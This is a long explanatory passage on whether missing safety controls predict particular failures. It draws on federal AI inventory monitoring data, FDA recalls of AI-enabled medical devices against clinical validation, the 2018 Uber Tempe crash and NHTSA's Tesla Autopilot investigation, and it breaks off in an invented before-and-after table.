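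Blank answers make the base rate very uncertain. Of the 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted 40 with established monitoring, 87 with monitoring in progress and 318 with no answer. It rightly does not treat a blank as a "no". The question did not apply to many of the systems with blank answers, because it covered only deployed systems, and percentages in Das and colleagues imply that about 227 of the 445 were deployed.

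If all 127 answers were about deployed systems, respondents left the question blank for another 100 deployed systems. Counting "in progress" as missing, the share of deployed systems without monitoring is 38% (87 of 227) if all 100 had monitoring and 82% (187 of 227) if none did. If a researcher found that 80% of failed systems lacked monitoring, the odds ratio would be 6.4 with the 38% base rate and 0.86 with the 82% base rate, which would make monitoring look slightly harmful.

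Even a completed answer may reveal little about a control. Das and colleagues found that many Justice Department entries used the same sentence for every safeguard question, stating that the case owner had relied on the department's AI governance practices. A keyword search would probably count that sentence as a control, though it describes none. An agency's statements can also conflict. FedScoop reports that a NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact system had proper guardrails, while its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

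Differences in how agencies fill in their entries could also produce a false link between controls and failure types. Das and colleagues found that 102 entries for deployed high-impact systems left the question about potential impacts blank, and 94 of those came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. Suppose its systems mostly make medical errors, while the Justice Department's mostly misidentify suspects. A coder who treats blanks as missing controls and stock sentences as controls in place would find that missing controls predict medical errors, even if the two departments took identical precautions. Comparing systems within the same agency would remove this error, provided the agency's answers differ between systems.

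## AI medical devices cleared without clinical validation and later recalled

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized and a separate database of recalls. Researchers who match the two can count the devices with no recall, which incident databases leave out. They can then compare how often devices fail with and without a control, whereas the aviation researchers could only compare accidents with other accidents.

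The control is clinical validation, a test of the device on data from real patients. Researchers check whether the company reported such a test in the summary that the FDA posts for most applications. The summary describes the evidence at clearance, before any recall, so the recall can't influence the coding. This avoids the circular coding in the study of 480 incidents and the hindsight that may have affected IBM's survey.

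Epidemiologists call this design a cohort study. The researcher starts with a whole group, records which members have the control, and follows all of them to see which fail. The FDA's list, which serves as the group here, may miss some devices because staff update it by hand at irregular intervals, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025).

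### Clearances and recalls

Most devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which it can often do with laboratory tests and a technical description. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval instead, which requires a clinical trial.

A recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules, and the correction may be a software fix. Manufacturers voluntarily started between 736 and 865 device recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). The FDA sorts recalls by severity. Class I covers devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and Class II generally involves temporary or reversible harm.

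Earlier research often looked only at recalled devices, which can give a misleading picture of how recall risk differs by approval route. MedTech Dive, for example, reported on a study of 157 heart devices with Class I recalls, about 71% of which had come through the 510(k) route. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed all 28,556 devices that entered the US market through 510(k) clearance or premarket approval from 2008 to 2017. About 97% of the recalled devices had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99% of all devices. Companies recalled 10.7% of the devices with 510(k) clearance and 27.1% of those with premarket approval.

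### Sixty recalled devices out of 950

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, accounting for 182 recall events. An event is one pairing of a recall number with a device, so a recall that covers three devices counts as three events.

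The researchers sorted the devices into three levels of validation: none, a retrospective test on existing patient data, and a prospective trial that collected new data. They used two methods to analyze recalls. The first, Kaplan–Meier, estimates the share of devices still free of recalls after a given time, even when some devices have only recently gone on sale. Suppose 4 of 100 devices are recalled in their first year, and another 36 are too new to have had a second year. Of the remaining 60, 3 are recalled in year two. The estimated chance of going two years without a recall is 96% × 95%, or about 91%. Counting 7 recalls among 100 devices would give 93%, because it treats the 36 new devices as if they had survived a second year.

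By this method, 96.6% of the AI devices had no recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The curve covers all the devices together, so it doesn't show whether recall rates differed by level of validation.

That comparison comes from a logistic regression that adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). The validation result could have contradicted the claim that validation prevents recalls, but it was consistent with it.

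The paper's averages for recalls per device are weaker evidence. Recalled devices without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. These averages leave out the 890 devices without a recall, so they can't show that validation makes a first recall less likely. A few products with many recalls can also raise the averages a great deal. In a similar set of 40 recalled devices, one product accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls.

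### The same comparison from raw counts

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) contains counts that can be used to make a simple table. It covers 903 AI devices, using information from the FDA's website, and separates devices whose summaries stated that no clinical study had been done from those whose summaries didn't mention one.

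| Clinical study, according to the FDA's website | Recalled | Not recalled | Total | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 13 | 492 | 505 | 2.6% |
| Stated not to exist | 17 | 201 | 218 | 7.8% |
| Not mentioned | 13 | 167 | 180 | 7.2% |
| All devices | 43 | 860 | 903 | 4.8% |

Companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one (odds ratio 3.2, 95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 6.7). Lee and colleagues had no separate category for summaries that don't mention a study, so they presumably counted those devices as unvalidated. Combining the second and third rows in the same way gives an odds ratio of 3.1, close to their 2.8. The two studies used nearly the same list of devices, so the agreement is more a check on the coding than independent confirmation.

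### What happens when time is taken into account

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 903 devices and 43 recalls with a model that estimates hazards from the time between authorisation and recall. A device's hazard is its risk of recall over a short period, such as the next month, if it has not been recalled so far. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If 1% of the remaining devices in one group are recalled in a given month and 2% in the other, the hazard ratio for that month is 2. The model assumes that this ratio stays the same over a device's whole life.

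Devices whose summary didn't mention a clinical study, and which may or may not have had one, had a hazard ratio for recall of 1.39 compared with devices that had one. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. For devices known to have had no study, the model's predictions imply a ratio of about 1.3. A typical device with no reported problems had an estimated 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it had none.

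The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference or even a slightly lower risk, but they don't rule out a large effect. It also includes 2.8, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The most quoted result is that devices with reports of use-related problems had a hazard ratio of 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71), which is compatible with anything from a trivial decrease in risk to a tenfold increase. Ren and colleagues counted a characteristic as raising the risk if the probability of a ratio above 1 was at least 80%. That is a lenient rule for a model with more than 30 characteristics. Without special precautions, about 40% of irrelevant characteristics would pass it in one direction or the other by chance. The researchers used a statistical prior that pulls weak effects towards 1, so the true proportion should be lower.

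Their paper also describes use-related problems as the most common trigger for recalls, which goes beyond the data. Twelve of the 43 recalled devices had a report of such a problem, but the study didn't record why companies recalled them. Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices, and only two had use error as the stated root cause.

Some of the reports were also field safety notices, which manufacturers issue in Europe when they correct a device. A company that finds a fault may issue a notice in Germany and a recall in the United States in the same week. The notice would then appear to predict the recall only because the same fault prompted both.

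### Why the estimate fell from about 3 to 1.4

One possible reason is that the later model removed confounding, the distortion that occurs when something else affects both the control and the failure. Another is that the prior used to limit chance findings also shrinks real effects when the data are thin. A third is that there were only 43 recalls for 30 characteristics.

The model also adjusted for problems reported after the device went on sale. Suppose 1,000 devices have no clinical study, 100 of them give wrong readings, and companies recall 30 of those 100. Another 1,000 devices each have a study. The studies caught most of the faults before sale, so only 30 devices give wrong readings and companies recall 9. The unstudied devices have more than three times as many recalls, but in both groups companies recall 30% of the devices that give wrong readings. A model that adjusts for wrong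 readings will therefore show no effect from the studies, even though they prevented 21 recalls.

The estimate of 1.39 may therefore understate the full effect of validation, while the estimates near 3 may be too high for the reasons below.

### Scanners and software

In the counts from Windecker and colleagues, 12.1% (29 of 239) of devices that combine software with hardware, such as CT scanners, were recalled, compared with 2.1% (14 of 664) of software-only devices. Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) for the same comparison, one of the few in their study with an interval that excludes 1. A scanner has motors and cables that can fail, and its maker may be able to get clearance with laboratory measurements of image quality instead of a clinical study. If hardware devices have clinical studies less often, missing studies will correlate with recalls even if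 validation doesn't prevent them.

Neither paper gives the number of hardware devices with and without a study. If hardware alone explained the gap in the table above, with every hardware device having a 12.1% chance of a recall and every software device 2.1%, about 23 of the 505 devices with a study (5%) and 216 of the 398 others (54%) would need to include hardware. Such a split seems unlikely, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, but this captures only some of the difference between hardware and software, since radiology includes both scanners and programs that read scans.

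Differences in device risk create a bias in the opposite direction. The FDA requires clinical trials for the devices most likely to hurt someone. This is why devices with premarket approval had more recalls in the study by Dubin and colleagues (hazard ratio 2.74, 2.19 to 3.44), even though trials don't make devices more dangerous.

The AI devices may show slight signs of the same pattern. Among the devices with a clinical study in the data from Windecker and colleagues, companies recalled 1 of the 193 with a retrospective study and 4 of the 53 with a prospective or randomised one. If validation prevents recalls, devices with better studies should be recalled less often. The recall counts are tiny, and the design of another 259 studies is unknown, but the data give little support to the proposal by Lee and colleagues that the FDA should require prospective evaluation to reduce recalls.

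It helps to compare devices with similar risks, as *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) does for 193 devices, all with premarket approval. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 33.3% of those tested in a single group of patients without controls had a Class I recall, compared with 6.3% of those tested against a concurrent control group. This difference favours the view that better evidence prevents serious failures, but the study tested many characteristics and found no consistent link between premarket evidence and recalls overall.

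### Time on the market

An older device has had more time to be recalled. Suppose companies recall 2% of validated devices and 2% of unvalidated devices each year. If the unvalidated devices have been on sale for four years on average and the validated ones for a year and a half, about 8% and 3% will have been recalled, which is nearly the gap in the table.

There is some evidence that newer devices come with more information. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied 691 AI devices and found that 35.8% of those cleared since 2021 reported efficacy results, compared with 23.8% of older ones. Lee and colleagues adjusted only for two broad periods, so they treated a device cleared in January 2020 like one cleared in the summer of 2024. The main advantage of the time-to-recall method is that it handles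 differences in clearance date properly. However, 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, so most devices had already passed through a risky period by the end of the study.

### Studies that companies did but didn't report

A device may have had a clinical study even if its summary doesn't include one. Windecker and colleagues searched only the FDA's website and note that companies may have given the agency evidence it didn't publish. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 39.4% of the devices they examined, though not always on the version the FDA had cleared. Some products, such as a program that sorts a radiologist's work list, don't need a clinical study.

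Such mistakes would usually make validation look less useful than it is. Suppose the true recall rates are 2% for devices with a validation study and 8% for those without, but a quarter of the devices listed as unstudied had actually been studied. That group's apparent rate would be 6.5%, and the ratio of the two rates would fall from 4 to about 3.3.

The opposite could happen if a detailed summary is a sign of a careful company. Such a company might report its studies, check its code and train its customers well, all of which would help keep its recall rate low. In the table, the recall rate was almost the same whether the summary said there had been no study (7.8%) or didn't mention one (7.2%). Perhaps most devices whose summaries didn't mention a study never had one, or perhaps the thoroughness of the paperwork matters more than the study. With 13 recalls in the group, it's hard to tell.

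### Recalls as a sign of vigilance

Companies decide on most recalls themselves, so a recall shows both that a device had a fault and that someone noticed it and acted. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early.

A more mundane explanation is that their devices are used more. If a fault shows up once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing it is about 10% after 100 uses and 99% after 5,000. Dubin and colleagues warn that frequency of use is a confounder that researchers can't easily adjust for, and neither study of AI recalls measured it. Lee and colleagues adjusted for stock-market listing, which accounts for some of the difference between large and small firms, but a listed company can still sell one product to 3,000 hospitals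 and another to 30.

Requiring a study after approval may have a similar effect. Among the 193 high-risk devices, 40.0% of those with a required study had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the others. The studies may have uncovered faults, or the FDA may have required them for the devices it trusted least.

Some failures also never appear in recall data. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. A company that sells only software can correct a wrong measurement overnight with such an update, while the maker of a scanner may have to send out engineers, so the exclusion would make hardware look worse. Dubin and colleagues mention Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant that its maker withdrew after serious safety concerns without a formal recall.

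As with monitoring and break-ins, vigilance makes validation look less beneficial than it is if the companies that validate their devices also follow up every complaint. It makes validation look more beneficial than it is if large manufacturers have excellent complaint departments but get scanners cleared without clinical studies.

### Does missing validation lead to one kind of recall?

All of this concerns the prevention claim. Testing the specificity claim requires a prediction about types of recall. Clinical validation tests a device on patient data, so it can reveal a missed tumour or a wrong heart rate, but not a battery that runs flat or a warning missing from the manual. If the specificity claim is right, devices without validation should have many more recalls than other devices for diagnostic and measurement errors, but about as many for physical hazards or labelling.

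The published data don't show whether missing clinical validation predicts a specific type of failure. Lee and colleagues recorded a cause for each of the 182 recall events, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 for delays or loss of function, 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical hazards. They broke the causes down by type of company but not by validation status. Diagnostic or measurement errors account for 60% of all the events, but this doesn't support the claim because the share could be the same among validated devices.

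Ren and colleagues report that use-related problems were associated with more recalls, and temperature and labelling problems with fewer. This comparison relates problem reports to recalls without regard to clinical studies, so it does not test specificity either. The labelling result is also based on 9 devices, 2 of which were recalled.

Such a test would be useful even to someone who cares only about prevention, because it can help detect confounding. Epidemiologists use the term "negative control outcome" for a failure that the control should not affect (the word "control" in this term means a comparison, not a safeguard). In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions. The exposure, here the lack of validation, must not cause the negative control outcome, and that outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest.

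In the following invented example, 500 devices have a clinical study and 500 don't. The comparison failure is a device that won't start up.

| What is going on | Diagnostic recalls, no study | Diagnostic recalls, study | Start-up recalls, no study | Start-up recalls, study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation prevents wrong diagnoses | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unvalidated devices come from careless companies | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
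| Some of each | 30 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The diagnostic recalls are the same in all three rows, with three times as many among the unvalidated devices, so only the start-up recalls can distinguish the explanations. If start-up recalls are also three times as common among the unvalidated devices, carelessness or some other bias can account for the whole gap. In the bottom row, they are 1.5 times as common. If the bias affects both kinds of recall equally, the lack of validation accounts for the remaining factor of 2 (3 ÷ 1.5).

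### Choosing the right comparison

Physical hazards meet the second condition poorly for AI devices, because a program that reads X-rays can't burn a patient. If unvalidated devices include hardware more often, they will have more recalls for physical hazards whether or not validation prevents wrong diagnoses. A researcher could avoid this by looking only at the 239 devices with hardware, of which 29 were recalled. The first condition holds better for retrospective studies than for prospective trials, which involve using the machine on people and so might also reveal a physical hazard.

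Labelling applies to both software and hardware, but Chen and colleagues found only two recalls with a labelling cause among 162. Companies were still investigating the cause of another 37.

Delays and loss of function look more promising. They caused 44 of the 182 recall events, and they affect software as well as scanners. Two of the 40 recalled devices that Lin and colleagues describe took too long to boot up. A retrospective study on stored images would be unlikely to catch a slow startup.

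The diagnostic error category would also need care. One of those 40 devices had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnoses, and a clinical study should catch that. Two others had lubricating grease that could cause artefacts in head scans. That fault can affect a diagnosis, but a study done before clearance wouldn't reveal it if it depends on how a particular batch was assembled, as it may. The people sorting the recalls should decide which faults validation could have caught without knowing which devices had been validated, because otherwise the coding could become circular.

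This comparison could also help account for differences in vigilance, since a company that follows up complaints will hear about start-up failures as well as wrong readings. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* cautions that the method works for this purpose only when differences in detection are the main suspected bias. Here, hardware differences are at least as likely a source of bias. *Negative controls* adds that a reassuring result can arise when two biases cancel out. Limiting the analysis to Class I recalls would reduce detection bias, because serious faults tend to come to light however closely a company monitors its devices. But at the general rate for 510(k) devices, 950 devices would produce only about seven Class I recalls.

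With only 60 recalled devices, even the best version of the test would give an uncertain result. Suppose 36 had a diagnostic fault and 15 a loss of function, and validation was missing for 30 of the 36 and 8 of the 15. The odds ratio between the two types of recall would be 4.4, a large difference, but its 95% confidence interval would be about 1.1 to 17. The FDA's list has since grown to 1,357 devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Researchers could publish their prediction now and test it on the roughly 400 newer devices as recalls occur.

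## Driver monitoring and crashes with inattentive drivers

Matching medical devices to recalls shows which devices failed, but not how a missing test led to any one recall. Crash investigations can show how a missing control led to a particular crash. For cars that partly drive themselves, the public record includes a detailed investigation of one death and a federal review of 956 crashes. Both are relevant to the link between driver monitoring and crashes with inattentive drivers.

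In this example, a person is supposed to supervise the car and take over when it makes a mistake. Driver monitoring is any measure that checks whether this person is paying attention and prompts them if not. It could be a sensor that detects hands on the wheel, a camera that follows the driver's eyes or a colleague in the passenger seat. The prevention claim is that cars with weak monitoring crash more often. The specificity claim is that the extra crashes are mostly ones an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.

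### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate companies, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

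According to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system kept changing its label for her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Meanwhile, the operator was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

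The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

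Several controls could have mattered that night, and they were in different states.

| Control | State at the time of the crash |
|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Switched off while Uber's system was driving |
| Volvo's detection of driver alertness | Switched off while Uber's system was driving |
| A second operator in the car | Dropped less than five months earlier |
| A camera facing the operator | Recording, but managers seldom reviewed the videos |
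| A formal safety plan and dedicated safety staff | Absent |

The second, third and fourth rows describe forms of driver monitoring. A coder who marked "driver monitoring" as just "missing" would not distinguish between a camera whose recordings managers rarely watched and a colleague who was no longer in the car.

After the crash, Uber told NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two employees in each car. The software claim is plausible, but engineers who know exactly how a crash unfolded can usually write software that handles it, so a fairer test would use situations they hadn't seen. Because Uber changed the software and the staffing together, even a perfect safety record later couldn't have shown which change was responsible.

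### "But for" reasoning

Investigators, like lawyers, often decide whether a missing control mattered by asking whether the accident would still have happened with the control in place. They change that one thing in the sequence of events and work out what would have followed.

At 45 miles an hour, the speed limit on that road, a car covers about 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 59 metres to stop. To stop in time, an attentive operator would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the car reached her. The system's sensors had picked her up at 5.6 seconds, or about 113 metres away. When the system detected the emergency, 24 metres were left, too few to stop. A sensor may detect someone in the dark before a person can see her, but the street was lit, so noticing her three seconds ahead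 seems achievable.

That calculation shows only that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. The mapping also requires that better monitoring would have made her attentive, which is a judgement about behaviour. If an alert had a 60% chance of getting her to look up in time, and an operator who was looking had a 90% chance of stopping, the alert would have had a 54% chance of preventing the crash, which is too low to say that it "would have prevented" it.

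The answer also depends on the kind of monitoring. Volvo's alertness feature judged drivers mainly by how steadily they kept the car in its lane, so it would have had little information about the driver while a computer was steering. Its absence probably made no difference, but a colleague in the passenger seat could have seen the phone.

The "but for" test is awkward for counting causes across many accidents because it can pick out several controls for one death. If a second operator, the Volvo's own brakes and better software would each have saved Herzberg, a tally of missing controls records three causes for one crash. The CASE researchers avoided this by giving each AI incident one primary label, but their rule for choosing that label determined much of the result.

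It is also possible that no missing control counts as a cause under the test. Suppose an alert would have worked only if the operator's hands had been near the wheel, and the company had neither alerts nor a rule requiring operators to keep their hands there. Adding either one alone would not have prevented the crash, so neither counts as a cause, even though adding both would have prevented it.

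### Analysing the whole system with STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an alternative accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which doesn't look for a single decisive gap. It attributes accidents to a failure to keep a system within safe limits, rather than to a hazard passing through holes in successive layers, as in the Swiss cheese model. The controllers responsible for keeping the system within those limits can be people, programs, companies or regulators. Each one gives instructions to the level below, gets feedback from it, and acts on a picture of what is happening there. If the feedback is missing or late, that picture becomes inaccurate and the controller gives the wrong instructions.

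CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying the model to an accident that has already happened. The analyst:

1. defines the system, the hazard and the limits that should have kept it safe, and sets out the events without assigning blame
2. draws the control structure, showing who controlled what and what feedback they received
3. works out, for each controller, what it did or failed to do and why that seemed reasonable at the time
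4. looks for problems that cut across the controllers, such as poor communication, safety culture or gradual change
5. recommends improvements and a way to check that they work

For Tempe, a short version of the control structure might look like this:

| Controller | What it controlled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Uber's testing on public roads | Little oversight of the test programme |
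| Uber's managers | The operators | Seldom reviewed the videos that could have shown distraction |
| The operator | The car, as a backup | Looked away, with no alert to bring her attention back |
| The driving system | Steering and brakes | Misclassified Herzberg and didn't predict her path |

This analysis explains why monitoring was weak better than a checklist does. Uber had a camera on the operator, but the feedback loop from the camera to the managers barely worked. The analysis also shows why adding a control can help less than expected. If Uber had installed an alarm without changing how managers dealt with operators who ignored it, the loop might have stayed broken.

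CAST is much less useful for testing a mapping. STAMP treats an accident as a result of inadequate control, so a competent analyst will find inadequate control in every accident, just as HFACS coders usually find failings at several levels. An analyst could draw the same diagram for a test programme that never hurt anyone and find many of the same weaknesses. Leveson designed CAST for learning from accidents, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not estimating risk.

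### What one crash can establish

Knowing the outcome makes this reasoning seem stronger than it is. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't. They were also largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them. An investigator who knows that Herzberg died months after Uber went from two operators to one can easily see that decision as an obvious mistake.

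Uber's managers had to judge the use of a single operator without knowing that a death would follow. Investigators didn't examine staffing decisions at other companies testing cars as carefully, because nobody had died in their tests. According to Fortune, General Motors' Cruise used two operators, which suggests that Uber's practice was not universal. But if half of all test miles had been driven with a single operator, and the number of operators made no difference to the risk, there would still have been a 50% chance that the one death involved a single-operator car.

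The Tempe investigation does show that the path in the mapping exists. An automated system missed a hazard, the supervisor wasn't looking, and no one noticed that she wasn't looking until it was too late. The crash also shows that putting a person behind the wheel is not enough to catch the system's errors. If the camera had shown an operator who was watching the road but had no time to react, the crash would not have supported the mapping.

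We can't learn from one crash how often weak monitoring leads to a death, or how much the risk would fall with better monitoring. For that we need data on many cars and the miles they drove.

### Tesla's Autopilot and 956 crashes

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver has to supervise it at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It widened the investigation in June 2022 under the number EA22-002.

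Before closing the investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be on. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three types. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

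| Crash type | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car drifted | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| All three | 251 | 216 | 467 |
| *Set aside: another driver at fault* | 83 | 82 | 165 |

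All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal crashes, and they killed 14 people. Frontal crashes are also the type that the mapping predicts most directly.

### How NHTSA established inattention

NHTSA couldn't ask most drivers what they had been looking at, so it inferred this from video and vehicle data. For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the earlier period, it could measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in 8. Five seconds is generally ample time to brake, so inattention is the natural explanation for the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least that long.

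NHTSA also found that in 82% of 135 incidents, drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78%, they either didn't steer or steered less than a second before it.

Like IBM's 92%, these percentages cover only failures, and drivers who brake in time tend not to crash. To link late braking to weak monitoring, NHTSA would have needed the same percentage for a comparison group, such as cars with stricter monitoring. A lack of attention is also partly built into the crash category, because NHTSA's closing summary describes the frontal crashes as ones in which an attentive driver had adequate time to respond.

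The evidence about the monitoring is stronger. NHTSA found that the drivers met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged when they crashed. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports data from 11 of the crashes at emergency scenes. The drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all.

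Tesla therefore had a control, but a distracted driver could still give the signs of engagement it checked for. In the scheme used for Sullivan & Cromwell's citation checks, it was ineffective, not absent. Calling the monitoring weak only because crashes happened would be circular, but NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers. It found Tesla an "industry outlier" that combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in many conditions. Autopilot also switched off its steering when a driver tried to adjust it by hand, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. Switching off may discourage drivers from helping to steer.

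### Why NHTSA didn't simply compare crash rates

The comparison with other manufacturers covered design, not crashes per mile. NHTSA had crash reports from all of them, but it didn't rely on a simple comparison of the numbers because the companies learn about crashes in different ways.

Teslas send data to the company after some crashes, mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only about 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags. Most other companies wait for customers to file a claim. Tesla could therefore report more crashes than another company with the same safety record, much as companies that monitor their networks can report more break-ins. NHTSA believes telemetry doesn't fully explain the difference in reports, but it published no adjusted rates.

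For the last quarter of 2022, Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot technology and one per 1.4 million miles without it, according to EV InFocus. These rates account for miles driven, which the NHTSA crash counts do not, but the two sets of miles are hardly comparable because drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. This difference in roads could produce nearly the same rates even if Autopilot had no effect. For example, a Tesla might crash once per 6 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere, with or without Autopilot. If highways made up 95% of Autopilot miles and 34% of other miles, the rates would be one crash per 4.8 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million without it.

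Insurance data offer a better comparison. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic braking.

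Both comparisons concern automation itself. Testing the mapping requires comparing cars with the same automation but different monitoring, and a December 2023 recall created roughly that situation.

### What the recall changed

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every US model with Autosteer. Tesla accepted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation, so the recall is not an admission that weak monitoring caused crashes.

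The fix was a five-part software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the parts and gives some reasons to doubt that they changed much.

| Problem | Change | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that Autosteer is off | Optional setting under which accidental steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Owners of existing cars must turn it on, and can turn it off while driving |
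| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | |
| Drivers stop supervising as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop supervising later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

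NHTSA closed the original investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another, RQ24-009, the same day to find out whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars and the agency's preliminary test results. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The covered-camera test partly supports his criticism, but it doesn't show how the update performs when the camera can see the driver.

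If the update barely changed the monitoring, crashes would continue at the old rate even if strong monitoring prevents most of them. A lack of improvement would then be evidence against the update but not against the mapping. Before comparing crashes, an analyst should confirm that drivers became more attentive. The number of warnings is a poor measure of attention. In another study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, people who drove a Tesla for several weeks learned to respond to reminders before they escalated, but still did other things between reminders.

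### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Suppose a company tightens its driver monitoring, and the year before and the year after look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal crashes on Autopilot | 200 | 80 | −60% |
| Miles on Autopilot | 500 million | 250 million | −50% |
| Frontal crashes per million miles | 0.40 | 0.32 | −20% |
| Crashes in which another car hit the Tesla from behind | 100 | 40 | −60% |
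| Those crashes per million miles | 0.20 | 0.16 | −20% |

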